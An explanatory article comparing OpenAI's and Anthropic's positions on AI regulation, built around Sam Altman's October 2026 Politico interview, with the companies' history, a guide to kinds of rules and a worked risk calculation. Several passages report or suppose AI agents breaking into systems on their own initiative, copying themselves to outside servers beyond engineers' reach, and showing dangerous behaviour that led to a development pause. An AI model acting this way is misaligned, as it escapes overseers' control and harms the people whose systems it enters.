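# How OpenAI and Anthropic differ on AI regulation: Sam Altman's October 2026 account and the record

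## The two companies and the debate over rules for advanced AI

OpenAI and Anthropic are artificial intelligence companies based in San Francisco. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic makes the Claude models and, according to the Bloomberg film *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), concentrates on products for businesses and programmers. GPT and Claude are large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks on a computer. The two companies compete for customers and researchers, and they argue publicly about what governments should require of AI companies. In October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that there was "a lot of daylight" between them.

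Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each for about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering ever. At the end of the first day, the company had a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI remains private. Investors in its latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, less than the $1.5 trillion it had first sought, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

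Anthropic also has higher sales. It reported run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's equivalent figure was nearing $50 billion in September, and the company expected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (2026). A fast-growing company's run rate is higher than its actual sales over the preceding months. Anthropic's actual third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Anthropic revenue jumps 46% ahead of $2 trillion IPO bid* (2026). Anthropic has also promised to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, which gives it a direct financial interest in any rule that could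 delay its next model.

Altman, a former head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, helped found OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in 2015. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a doctorate in biophysics and joined OpenAI from Google in 2016. He led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that preceded ChatGPT, and rose to vice president of research.

### How Anthropic came out of OpenAI

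In December 2020 Amodei and six colleagues told an OpenAI staff meeting that they were resigning. Within weeks about a dozen people had left, including his sister Daniela, and the group founded Anthropic. The fullest accounts of why they left are a Wall Street Journal history that To Vima republished and a September 2026 article in The Atlantic by Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book. Both rely heavily on the memories of people who took a side.

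One of the earliest disagreements was over whom AI's makers should tell about what was coming. In early 2016, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its president, argued at the San Francisco house the Amodeis shared with friends that they should inform all 300 million Americans. Amodei thought it better to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Brockman came to see this disagreement as the core difference between the two companies.

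A fundraising idea did more damage. In 2017 OpenAI needed money, and Brockman proposed selling governments artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). According to the Journal, the buyers would be the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling to Russia or China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* summarises The Atlantic's version, which describes an auction between governments and an email in which Amodei warned that the plan would worsen an arms race. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

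The later quarrels were mostly about trust and rank. Amodei agreed to stay in 2018 after Altman promised that Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge, then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him. Amodei kept a record of times he believed Altman had misled him. When OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, Amodei pressed to protect a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed it to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. Altman replied that Microsoft would not accept this, but Amodei did not take his word for it.

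OpenAI's leaders had grievances too. Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. Brockman, in a written review, accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power to create bureaucratic processes and get her way. Altman still went to Dario Amodei's house in late 2020 to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board and did not work with Brockman. The talks over the exit, which Amodei's group code-named "the Divorce", covered how many staff could leave, how long each side would refrain from poaching, and whether either could criticise the other publicly, according to 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026).

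Amodei has emphasized different reasons for leaving OpenAI at different times. In an interview with Fortune (2023), he described a group with two strong beliefs: that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, and that this alone would not give models good values, so safety work was also needed. Speaking to The Decoder, he attributed the departure to leaders whose motives he thought were insincere, not to technical disagreements. He told Bloomberg much the same in June 2026. Business Today reported him saying that there was no point in arguing "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". A summary of the extended interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), also lists dishonesty among his reasons.

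These explanations can all be true, and the Journal adds that power and credit mattered as well as safety. The most useful document for the argument over regulation is a memo that Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI, which described two kinds of AI company. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, tries to improve the world by building and selling products. A "public-good" company does safety research and works on the dangers and opportunities of AGI. Amodei thought the best mixture was 75% public good and 25% market. That ratio is hard to see in a company that has just made the largest share offering in history. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the AI boom might have come later without the rivalry, so the split may even have sped up the technology that worried him.

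### What the rules are meant to prevent

Most proposals for AI safety rules apply only to frontier models, the most capable models of their time. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but is far less capable than the best models now. Because the frontier moves, lawmakers often define it by the computing power used to train a model. California's 2025 safety law, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

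The easiest danger to picture is misuse, which means people using AI for harm such as scams or hacking. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had thwarted what it described as the first documented large cyberattack that AI had carried out without much human help.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. For example, a model that manages a company's servers might copy itself to outside machines where the engineers cannot shut it down. This could happen without anyone intending harm. It could also happen inside the laboratory, months before any customer sees the model, and a rule that takes effect only at release would then come too late.

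Another concern is concentration of power, in which a few companies, people or states hold so much AI capability that others cannot check them. Examples would be a government that alone had an AI able to break into any computer, or a company that could do the work of whole industries. The television interviewer Anderson Cooper raised this concern with Amodei by asking who had elected him and Altman, and Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

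Remedies for one of these dangers can make another worse. If only three companies may build the strongest models, inspectors have fewer places to watch for misuse and loss of control, but those companies gain power. Much of the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic is over how to weigh these dangers against each other.

### From pledges to licences

"Regulation" covers measures of very different strength. The weakest is the voluntary pledge. If a company breaks one, its customers may complain, but no regulator enforces it. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made such pledges to the White House, including one to test their systems before release.

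A transparency law requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The state can punish developers that fail to do so, but it cannot block a model. A developer with poor procedures can comply by describing them accurately, just as a food manufacturer can use as much sugar as it likes if it prints the amount on the label. Supporters hope that customers, journalists and investors will react to what they read.

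Mandatory testing requires someone to examine a model for specified dangers, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. It does not necessarily give anyone the power to act on the result. In England, for example, someone selling a house must normally obtain an energy certificate first, but a very poor grade does not prevent the sale. Much also depends on who does the testing, which may be the developer, a government agency or a third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests a company's models or safety practices. An outside body is worth little if the company chooses it, pays it and decides what it may see.

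A power to block release lets the state act on test results. A health inspector has a similar power to close a restaurant kitchen, but must find a hazard, such as rats, and defend the order if the owner appeals. Bills that look alike can therefore differ greatly in how grave the danger must be, how much evidence the government needs, and whether an official can give the order or has to persuade a judge.

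Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before it may train or release a model, much as a drug company needs a regulator's approval before it may sell a new medicine. The developer has to show that the model is safe enough. If the regulator is slow or short of staff, the model is delayed, whereas if the regulator only had the power to block models, the release would go ahead unless it acted in time.

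The order is only a rough guide to how much a rule will affect what companies do. Heavy fines under a transparency law could change a company's conduct more than a compulsory test that every model passes. The scale still helps in interpreting what companies say about themselves, since two firms can both "support regulation" and mean measures as different as a food label and a drug approval.

### Who gains from a rule, and how far it reaches

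Critics of strict rules often warn of regulatory capture, in which rules shaped by or for established firms shut out competitors. In many American states, for example, boards that include working barbers and hairdressers decide how many hours of training a newcomer must complete. In AI, critics worry about fixed costs. If compulsory testing cost $10 million a year, OpenAI could cover it with about two hours of revenue, while a start-up of ten people might have to close. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. A rule that benefits a large firm is also not necessarily bad, since it can protect the public as well.

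In the United States, the debate is also about whether the federal government or the states should make the rules. Under pre-emption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. For instance, federal law sets the health warning on cigarette packets, and states may not require a different one. Fortune noted that there were no federal rules on AI safety, while all 50 states had introduced some kind of AI legislation. A company that asks Congress for a national standard may therefore be asking for more regulation or less, depending on how strict the national law is and how many state laws it would override.

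Open-weight models limit what regulators can do. Anyone can download and run such a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025 under the name gpt-oss. Once copies have spread, no regulator can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards, so a power to block release is useful only before publication and only against developers within the government's reach. Open weights also address concentration of power fairly directly, because the developer can no longer decide who uses the model. Under restricted release, by contrast, the developer gives a model only to chosen users, such as security teams that will use it to repair software flaws.

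### The reputations before autumn 2026

Before autumn 2026, Anthropic had a reputation for wanting more regulation and OpenAI for preferring lighter rules. Political donations were part of the evidence. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safety and regulation and that opposed political committees funded by OpenAI's investors. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to a committee supporting President Trump. Amodei, speaking to colleagues, called that donation "evil". The donations are better evidence of Anthropic's views than of OpenAI's, since Brockman and OpenAI's investors can hold political views that the company does not.

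Anthropic's reputation is also part of what it sells. According to the Journal, its internal brand strategy presents the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, which Amodei has likened to tobacco firms. Tangermann (2026) noted in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that the prospectus for the company's share offering warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is an unusual warning to give investors, though companies use a prospectus to list every danger over which shareholders might later sue.

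On jobs, at least, the two chief executives have changed their message in similar ways. Amodei once predicted that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. By August 2026 he was describing AI as a multiplier of output, and Altman had also softened his message as both companies prepared to sell shares, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei wrote that month that the public's dislike of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", and that people suspect companies and governments of looking for new ways to cheat them. Because both companies now have so much to gain or lose, the bills they have backed or fought are better evidence of what they want than their descriptions of themselves.

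## What Altman told Politico, and the argument behind it

Politico published its interview with Altman on Sunday 4 October 2026, to launch Decoded, its new daily technology newsletter and podcast. The interview quotations below come from other outlets, which cut his answers at different points. One of the cuts changes whom he seems to be criticising.

### What Altman said

Brendan Bordelon, a senior technology reporter at Politico, interviewed Altman. *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Bordelon asked how Altman's worldview differed from Amodei's. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a narrower question, about new rules for AI. Altman answered that there was "a lot of daylight".

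TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* has the longest version of what Altman said next. He contrasts OpenAI with "some of the stricter AI safety people" and says OpenAI believes that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for "people having the agency", by which he seems to mean the freedom to decide for themselves what to do with it. Most outlets left out the mention of stricter safety people, so the sentence reads as a contrast with Anthropic alone. Given the question, Altman may well have had Anthropic in mind, but his words apply at least as well to campaigners who want to ban frontier development outright.

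He tied this tolerance to regulation. The lighter rules OpenAI favours mean accepting that "some bad things are going to happen as society figures out the resilience". Resilience here means being able to absorb an attack and recover from it, as when bank staff learn to recognise a cloned voice on the phone.

Altman also said he would refuse a bargain that promised no major hacks, no misuse and "zero scams", because he thinks people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI, which implies a ratio of at least a hundred to one. What he would have to give up in return is reported only in paraphrase. Kanchwala, in *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'*, describes it as restricting the technology, and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it as severe limits on access.

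Wheatley's *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* (2026) gives the fullest version of the remark about a single laboratory. Altman said he understood, but disagreed with, people who think AI is so powerful and dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco should have it", keep anything bad from happening and work out how to "dole out the benefits". He did not name the lab, and OpenAI is also in San Francisco, but the remark followed a question about Anthropic, so most listeners would take him to mean Anthropic. Kanchwala explicitly links the remark to Anthropic and presents it as Altman's comment on an accusation of regulatory capture that technology advisers close to President Trump have made against the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*, quotes him calling the one-lab approach "a completely unacceptable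 trade-off". Wheatley and Kanchwala also report that he used those words about this approach, but neither quotes the full sentence.

Altman said the world should accept "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand", but not "the really catastrophic risk", such as "a serious loss of control to AI". He added that shutting people out of AI in the name of safety was also "a way that this can go horribly wrong".

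Some of the coverage of the interview is reporters' summary. Wheatley writes that Altman agrees with Amodei on the need for regulation, differs on how heavy it should be, and supports tough rules in some areas. Wheatley does not quote Altman saying any of this or name the areas. Two headlines also put "harm" in quotation marks, but the quotations in the articles use the words "bad things".

Anthropic's answer is available only in paraphrase. Stanciuc reports that a spokesperson told Politico the company's proposed rules apply only to frontier models. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the rules would cover every chatbot, since a school's homework helper that runs on a small model would be unaffected. It is a weaker reply to Altman's complaint, because frontier models probably bring the largest benefits and a person can reasonably object to losing access to them. It also doesn't address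 who should have those models, which Amodei has discussed at length elsewhere.

### The reaction

The response was mostly hostile, and the timing made it worse. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in the week before the interview OpenAI had announced a pause in developing its frontier models, because its next one had shown too many signs of dangerous behaviour. Agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built on earlier models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tangermann took Altman to be asking for a free pass while AI systems break into the computers of foreign governments. The charge is partly fair, because Altman had included major hacks among the things he would not insist on preventing, though he had excluded a serious loss of control.

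Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, shared a clip of the interview the next day and asked which bad things people should accept. He suggested the loss of tens of millions of jobs, a surveillance state, a mental health crisis among children, a global financial crisis and "mass extinction", as The News International's *US politician slams Sam Altman over 'accept some bad things happening' remark* (2026) reported. He ended the post by demanding "Pause advanced AI NOW!", and Common Dreams' *'Global Financial Crisis?* (2026) led with that demand. Extinction does not belong on the list, because Altman had ruled out accepting catastrophic risks. The other items are harder to place. Mass unemployment, for example, is clearly not a scam, and Altman neither accepted nor excluded it.

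Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, objected to having "a handful of tech oligarchs get to make that decision" for everyone else. Sunil notes that the week before, Florida had asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Unlike Sanders's complaint, DeSantis's would apply even if Altman had weighed the good and harm correctly, because it concerns who gets to decide.

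Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry, paraphrased Altman's message as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) reported "horror" among critics. Two days after the interview, Aronoff's *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (2026) argued that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. That is a good reason to compare Altman's words with what OpenAI has asked of lawmakers, but less reason to ignore them, since a company that lobbies for light rules needs an argument for them and this is the one its chief executive gives.

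Fortune called the remarks a "tone shift", according to Sunil. Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development. He also called a 10% risk of AI killing people by the end of the decade unacceptable. The two interviews sound different but do not conflict, because in September he was talking about the end of humanity and in October mainly about hacks and scams.

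### Earlier versions of the argument

Altman had already been making the same case publicly all summer when Marcus accused him of "saying the quiet part out loud". In July, according to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*, he claimed that people have suffered lasting harm every time they have given up freedom for security, and that OpenAI wanted to put AI in the hands of citizens.

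In August he developed the point with the podcaster David Senra. He worried both that AI might escape human control and that most people might lose their voice as AI changed the world. He thought the first fear could bring about the second outcome, because people who are "so nervous about the magnitude of those risks" come to feel that they must protect everyone else, SiliconANGLE reported. On this account, supporters of the single San Francisco laboratory are sincere people whom fear has led to a bad conclusion.

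By September he was less generous. Speaking to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, at a summit for technology ministers, he described OpenAI as "the pragmatic centrists". Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that he also spoke to the news site about "doomerism — for the sake of trying to have more power". The argument he gave Politico does not depend on this claim about motive, because people's reasons for wanting one company to control the most powerful AI do not determine whether it is a good idea.

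### The argument step by step

Put in order, Altman's remarks amount to something like this:

1. If most people can use powerful AI, they will do far more good with it than harm.
2. Nobody can prevent all of the harm without controlling access tightly.
3. Tight control puts AI, and the power that comes with it, in very few hands.
4. People lose more by being shut out in this way than they would lose to hacks and scams.
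5. Catastrophic risks are an exception, and the world should refuse to run them.

Governments should therefore regulate lightly, guard against catastrophe and accept the remaining harm. This conclusion follows reasonably well if all five premises are true, so any serious flaw is probably in the premises.

### Whether the good outweighs the harm

Altman gave a ratio but no evidence for it. TechSpot was unimpressed, weighing job losses, pollution from data centres and copyright infringement against benefits it considered mostly scientific, and often small and experimental. This leaves out the everyday writing, translating and programming that OpenAI's customers pay for, and people seldom keep paying for something they find useless. However, sales are a poor measure of harm, because someone who loses money to an AI scam may never have bought anything from an AI company.

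Adding up good and harm also hides who gets which. Suppose a model saves a million office workers an hour a week each, but also lets a gang clone voices and empty the savings accounts of 500 pensioners. The net benefit may be huge, but the pensioners are still ruined. The United States taxes each dose of the common childhood vaccines and uses the money to compensate the few people the vaccines injure. A levy on AI companies could compensate scam victims in the same way. Without such a scheme, "the world" in Altman's sentence includes one group that gets most of the benefits and another that bears most of the harm.

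Altman can reasonably reply that restriction also has victims, whom nobody can name. Reporters can interview a pensioner who has lost her savings, but if a patient dies because the hospital had no access to a model that would have recognised the disease, neither the family nor the doctors will ever know that this was the reason. Any count that includes only visible victims will therefore be biased towards restriction.

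Altman could also reply, in line with his remark about resilience, that the harm should shrink as people adapt. Card fraud is an encouraging precedent, because banks now run software that flags odd payments, and card use has kept growing. But banks had decades to learn, whereas AI companies release better models several times a year. The people and institutions slowest to adapt, such as the very old or a small hospital with one computer technician, would suffer most in the meantime.

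### What it would take to stop all misuse

Preventing all misuse would indeed require very tight control, but hardly anybody is asking for zero misuse. Preventing every road death would require a ban on driving, but seat belts and drink-driving laws prevent many deaths and leave nearly everyone on the road. The bargain Altman refuses is like the driving ban, so we can learn little from his refusal about AI rules that are more like seat belts.

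Reducing much of the misuse does not require control over AI. A bank that holds the first large transfer to a new payee for a day gives the victim time to notice a scam, whichever model wrote the message and whoever had access to it. Measures like this help Altman's practical case by making open access safer, but they weaken his argument because a society can use them to reduce misuse considerably without moving towards a single gatekeeper.

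Altman could answer that moderate rules do not stay moderate. Officials get blamed for disasters they allowed but rarely for benefits they delayed, so every incident adds a rule and few rules are ever removed. Airline passengers still faced limits on liquids many years after the 2006 plot that prompted them. A regulator that set out to prevent the worst misuse might, after a series of scandals, end up trying to prevent all of it. This is the best argument for his premise. But a statute can guard against such drift by naming the dangers that justify intervention, setting deadlines for the regulator and expiring unless legislators renew it. The concern supports limits like these at least as much as it supports lighter regulation in general.

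### Whether control means one company

Strict rules are compatible with many competing firms. Aviation authorities examine every airliner design before it may carry passengers, yet hundreds of airlines compete and anyone with a ticket can fly. A government could likewise let any laboratory sell any model that passed a set of tests, so several laboratories would share the market and the public would keep its access. Amodei, Altman's main rival, has proposed a regulator modeled on aviation's, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, so a choice between OpenAI's lighter touch and a single laboratory leaves out his proposal.

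Altman has himself described another alternative. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in the summer he wanted government, rather than any one company, to hold the tools for slowing AI development and to decide when to use them, acting through democratic processes. This is also his best answer to DeSantis. But it fits awkwardly with light regulation, because a government that can slow a whole industry has much more power than one that can only fail a single model in a test.

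The premise looks stronger given the cost of compliance. Certification is one reason Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners. Slow, expensive tests of frontier models could likewise reduce the number of laboratories building them from half a dozen to two, even if nobody intended that.

OpenAI is also a gatekeeper, which complicates the contrast with a single gatekeeper. It sells closed models, as Axios points out, so it decides who may use them, for what and at what price. A customer whom OpenAI cuts off can go to Google or Anthropic, which is a real advantage over a world with one laboratory, but the customer is still choosing among a few gatekeepers. Open-weight models have no gatekeeper, and OpenAI supports investment in them. But Altman has also warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from rivals' open models and suggested that OpenAI could help its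 customers defend themselves. He may be right on both counts, but his warning is close to the reasoning he criticises in others, that AI is dangerous in the wrong hands and a San Francisco company can offer protection.

In remarks that Sunil quotes, Altman has also said that no laboratory has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the aims people intend, and that he gets nervous about developers who carry on training because "their model is a nice guy". On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's share sale, Katz (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* that his doubts extended to Anthropic by name. If no laboratory has earned full trust, giving everything to one of them would be reckless, but a government should also hesitate to regulate five of them only lightly.

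### Freedom and protection

Altman values agency for its own sake as well as for the good that people do with it. Suppose one laboratory held the best AI and used it to cure diseases, stop every scam and share the profits. If this made people richer and safer than open access would, the arrangement would be better on a count of good and harm alone. Altman would still reject it, because people would have lost "control and agency over the future".

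One practical reason to agree with him is that the laboratory's leaders could change or make a mistake, and a public with no other supplier and no influence over the company could do little about it. The public may never regain its say over a technology it depends on, whereas a scam victim can sometimes recover the money and can at least warn others. Irreversible losses deserve extra weight, which is also the usual reason for taking catastrophes so seriously.

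Altman's July claim that people always suffer when they exchange freedom for security goes too far. In the early 1960s the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that many other countries allowed. The refusal limited companies' freedom to sell the drug and patients' freedom to buy it, but it spared most American families the severe birth defects that thalidomide caused in thousands of children elsewhere. Altman could fairly respond that drug regulators also delay good medicines. So someone has to estimate the harm each proposed rule would do, and a general law about freedom and security doesn't help with that.

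Misuse of AI also takes away freedom. A woman whose former partner uses AI to get into her phone has less control over her life, and so do the residents of a town whose hospital has lost its computers to hackers. Some of the harms Altman regards as a tradeoff for liberty therefore reduce the liberty of people who did not choose them.

### The exception for catastrophe

The exception means Altman accepts some limits on what is released and to whom. It also narrows his disagreement with Anthropic, because the strictest rules under discussion mainly address catastrophic risks, which both companies say they want to prevent. The companies still disagree about which risks count as catastrophic and how early to act on them.

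Altman asks whether a risk is bounded and whether people understand it. A voice-cloning scam passes both tests because the victim can lose only what she has and the police know how the scam works. An engineered virus fails because nobody could say in advance how many people it would kill. Hacking is less clear. When a criminal uses AI to break into a company, that is misuse, some of which Altman would tolerate. When an AI agent breaks in on its own initiative, as happened at Hugging Face, the hack is also a loss of control, though perhaps not a "serious" one.

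A small incident and the beginning of a large one can look alike. Suppose engineers discover that an AI agent has copied its own files to an outside server. The agent may have been clumsily trying to finish a task, in which case deleting the copy will end the matter, or it may have made twenty other copies that nobody has found. At first, the engineers have the same log files in either case. A policy of tolerating small incidents but not large ones works only if someone can tell them apart in time, and nobody has much practice doing that with systems this new.

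Altman could say that he is willing to treat such cases as emergencies. He can tolerate scams without tolerating unexplained behaviour by an agent. A company can investigate every such case and stop training when necessary, while still letting the public use its models for ordinary work. Some of his promises fit this answer. According to Stanciuc, for example, he said in September that OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its staff.

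The same model often has both ordinary and dangerous uses. The skill that lets it repair a bank's software also lets it find a way to break into it. Caution about the dangerous use therefore restricts the ordinary one too, and the earlier that caution has to start, the more access people lose. If it has to start early enough, the exception covers most of what Altman wanted to keep open.

### A worked example

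Some invented numbers help show where the disagreement lies. Suppose that over some period open access to frontier AI produces 1,000 units of good and 10 units of ordinary harm, such as scams and hacks, while restricting access produces 300 units of good and 1 of harm. A catastrophe would do 1,000,000 units of harm. The units could be millions of dollars or years of healthy life, since only the proportions matter.

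| Policy | Good | Ordinary harm | Good minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
| Restriction | 300 | 1 | 299 |

Leaving catastrophe aside, open access is better by 990 − 299 = 691 units. Now let the chance of catastrophe be *p* under open access and *q* under restriction. The expected cost of catastrophe (its size multiplied by its probability) is 1,000,000 × *p* in one case and 1,000,000 × *q* in the other. Open access wins only if the extra expected cost is smaller than its advantage:

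1,000,000 × (*p* − *q*) < 691, or *p* − *q* < 0.000691

So open access is the better policy only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than about 0.07 percentage points, or roughly one chance in 1,450.

Scams barely affect this result. If they became ten times worse under open access, rising from 10 units of harm to 100, the threshold would fall only from 0.07 to 0.06 percentage points. Without any risk of catastrophe, ordinary harm would have to reach 701 units to cancel the advantage of open access. On these numbers, Altman is right that scams are a poor reason to restrict AI. But his ratio of good to harm does not settle the matter, because open access produces more net good even though it yields 100 units of good per unit of harm and restriction yields 300.

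The size of the catastrophe matters far more. If the harm is 10,000 units, as it might be in a severe financial crisis, open access can raise the risk by nearly seven percentage points and still be the better choice. If the harm is 100 million units, open access can raise the risk by only 0.0007 points. Sanders's list covers this whole range, from job losses to extinction, so the question "which bad things?" was more important than it may have sounded.

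The result also depends on which alternative open access is compared with. Suppose several laboratories could sell any model that passed a safety test, and that this produced 800 units of good and 4 of harm, a net 796. Open access would then be better by only 194 units, and that advantage would disappear if it added more than about 0.02 percentage points of risk compared with that system. Altman's case looks strongest when the alternative is a single laboratory, which may be why he chose that as the opposing view.

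The missing number is the difference in risk between the two policies, but published estimates of the chance of disaster cover only the total risk from AI. Shontell gives Elon Musk's estimate as 10–20% and Amodei's as 10–25%. If the total were 15% under open access and 14.95% under restriction, the difference would be 0.05 points and the comparison would favor open access, even though both totals are high. It would favor restriction if the totals were 1% and 0.9%, because the difference would be 0.1 points. The estimates are also far too rough for this purpose, since Musk's range alone is about 145 times as wide as the threshold.

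Altman's refusal to accept catastrophic risk doesn't settle the question either. Taken literally, it would rule out open access if that added any risk at all. He can hardly mean that, because every new frontier model, including OpenAI's, probably adds a little. He has rejected a risk of 10%, but the figure that would decide the question here is far lower.

His best argument is that restricting access may not lower the risk. A single laboratory might make an error that no outsider could catch, or its leaders might use their monopoly to take power, which many people would also call a catastrophe. If the chance of disaster were 2% with open access and 2.1% with one laboratory in charge, open access would be both more useful and safer. Supporters of restriction answer that each additional developer and user is another chance for something to go wrong, and that competition gives everyone a reason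 to hurry.

Given the table's numbers, someone who thinks open access adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk should favour restriction even if nobody ever uses AI for a scam, but someone who thinks it adds only a thirtieth of a point should favour open access even if scams become thirty times worse.

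## Whether Anthropic wants one lab in control

If Altman had Anthropic in mind when he spoke of a single San Francisco laboratory, he attributed to it a much stronger view than Amodei has expressed publicly. Arguments about Anthropic and power tend to mix up three claims:

- One laboratory should control the most powerful AI.
- Only a few laboratories will be able to build it, whatever anybody wants.
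- Safety rules will leave fewer laboratories than there would otherwise be.

Only the first describes something a person might want. The other two are predictions, and people can predict things they don't want. An engineer may say that only a handful of countries can afford to put people into orbit without thinking that one country should own space. Someone who wants ten laboratories may also support a rule that leaves three, because they misjudged the cost of complying.

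### A second-hand remark

The closest thing to evidence that Amodei wants one company in charge is hearsay. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast *All-In* that several people he trusted had told him Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Baker thought this fitted a vision in which only Anthropic and the US government decided who could use very powerful AI, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and formerly President Trump's AI czar, noted that Amodei himself had not directly addressed it.

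Baker then partly backed down. He thanked an Anthropic researcher for "setting the record straight", but added that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it because it matched what Amodei says publicly.

Even if Amodei did say it, the remark was a forecast, and an odd one, since it covered every private company and not just AI laboratories. It would still be troubling, because a chief executive who expects his firm to take over the economy, and keeps building it, ought to explain why everyone else should accept that.

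Anthropic faced a similar accusation in 2025, during a dispute with the chipmaker Nvidia, and denied that Amodei had ever claimed only Anthropic could build AI safely. Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build safer systems. That idea requires more than one lab.

### What Amodei has written about power

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei ranked the actors he feared might use powerful AI to seize or keep power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies. He admitted that it was "somewhat awkward" to name AI companies as the head of one. They own the data centres, train the models and know best how to use them, and some have hundreds of millions of users. They lack a state's legitimacy, so much of what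 they would need to do to take power would be illegal or look suspicious. But he wrote that they could use their products to brainwash their customers.

He doubted that ordinary corporate governance would be enough, because it is designed to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to use their products for propaganda, and not to let any individual use large amounts of computing power without accountability. The last promise addresses something close to Altman's scenario, because without it a chief executive could use a million copies of an unreleased model to try to swing an election without telling the board.

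Amodei also worried about the concentration of wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of the American economy, which would be roughly $600 billion today, and Elon Musk already had more. Amodei thought AI could produce personal fortunes in the trillions. He argued that democracy depends partly on the economy needing ordinary people's work, so governments will have less reason to listen to ordinary people if AI does that work. His remedies included progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies. A month later, Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reported Amodei's unease at how power in the industry had become concentrated "overnight" and by accident.

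By June, Amodei had made the point more generally. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worried that AI would soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he wanted checks on both. His example of an overly powerful company was the East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule much of India. To check companies, he proposed regulation, including a government power to block dangerous models, and more separation of powers within each firm.

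Most of his proposals on civil liberties would limit the state. He wanted to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and close the loophole that lets agencies buy Americans' data in bulk. He also proposed that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have AI at least as capable as the government's. A shopkeeper disputing a tax bill, for example, could use a model as good as the tax office's. This proposal would be hard to reconcile with a single lab rationing access, because the shopkeeper and the tax office would depend on the same supplier.

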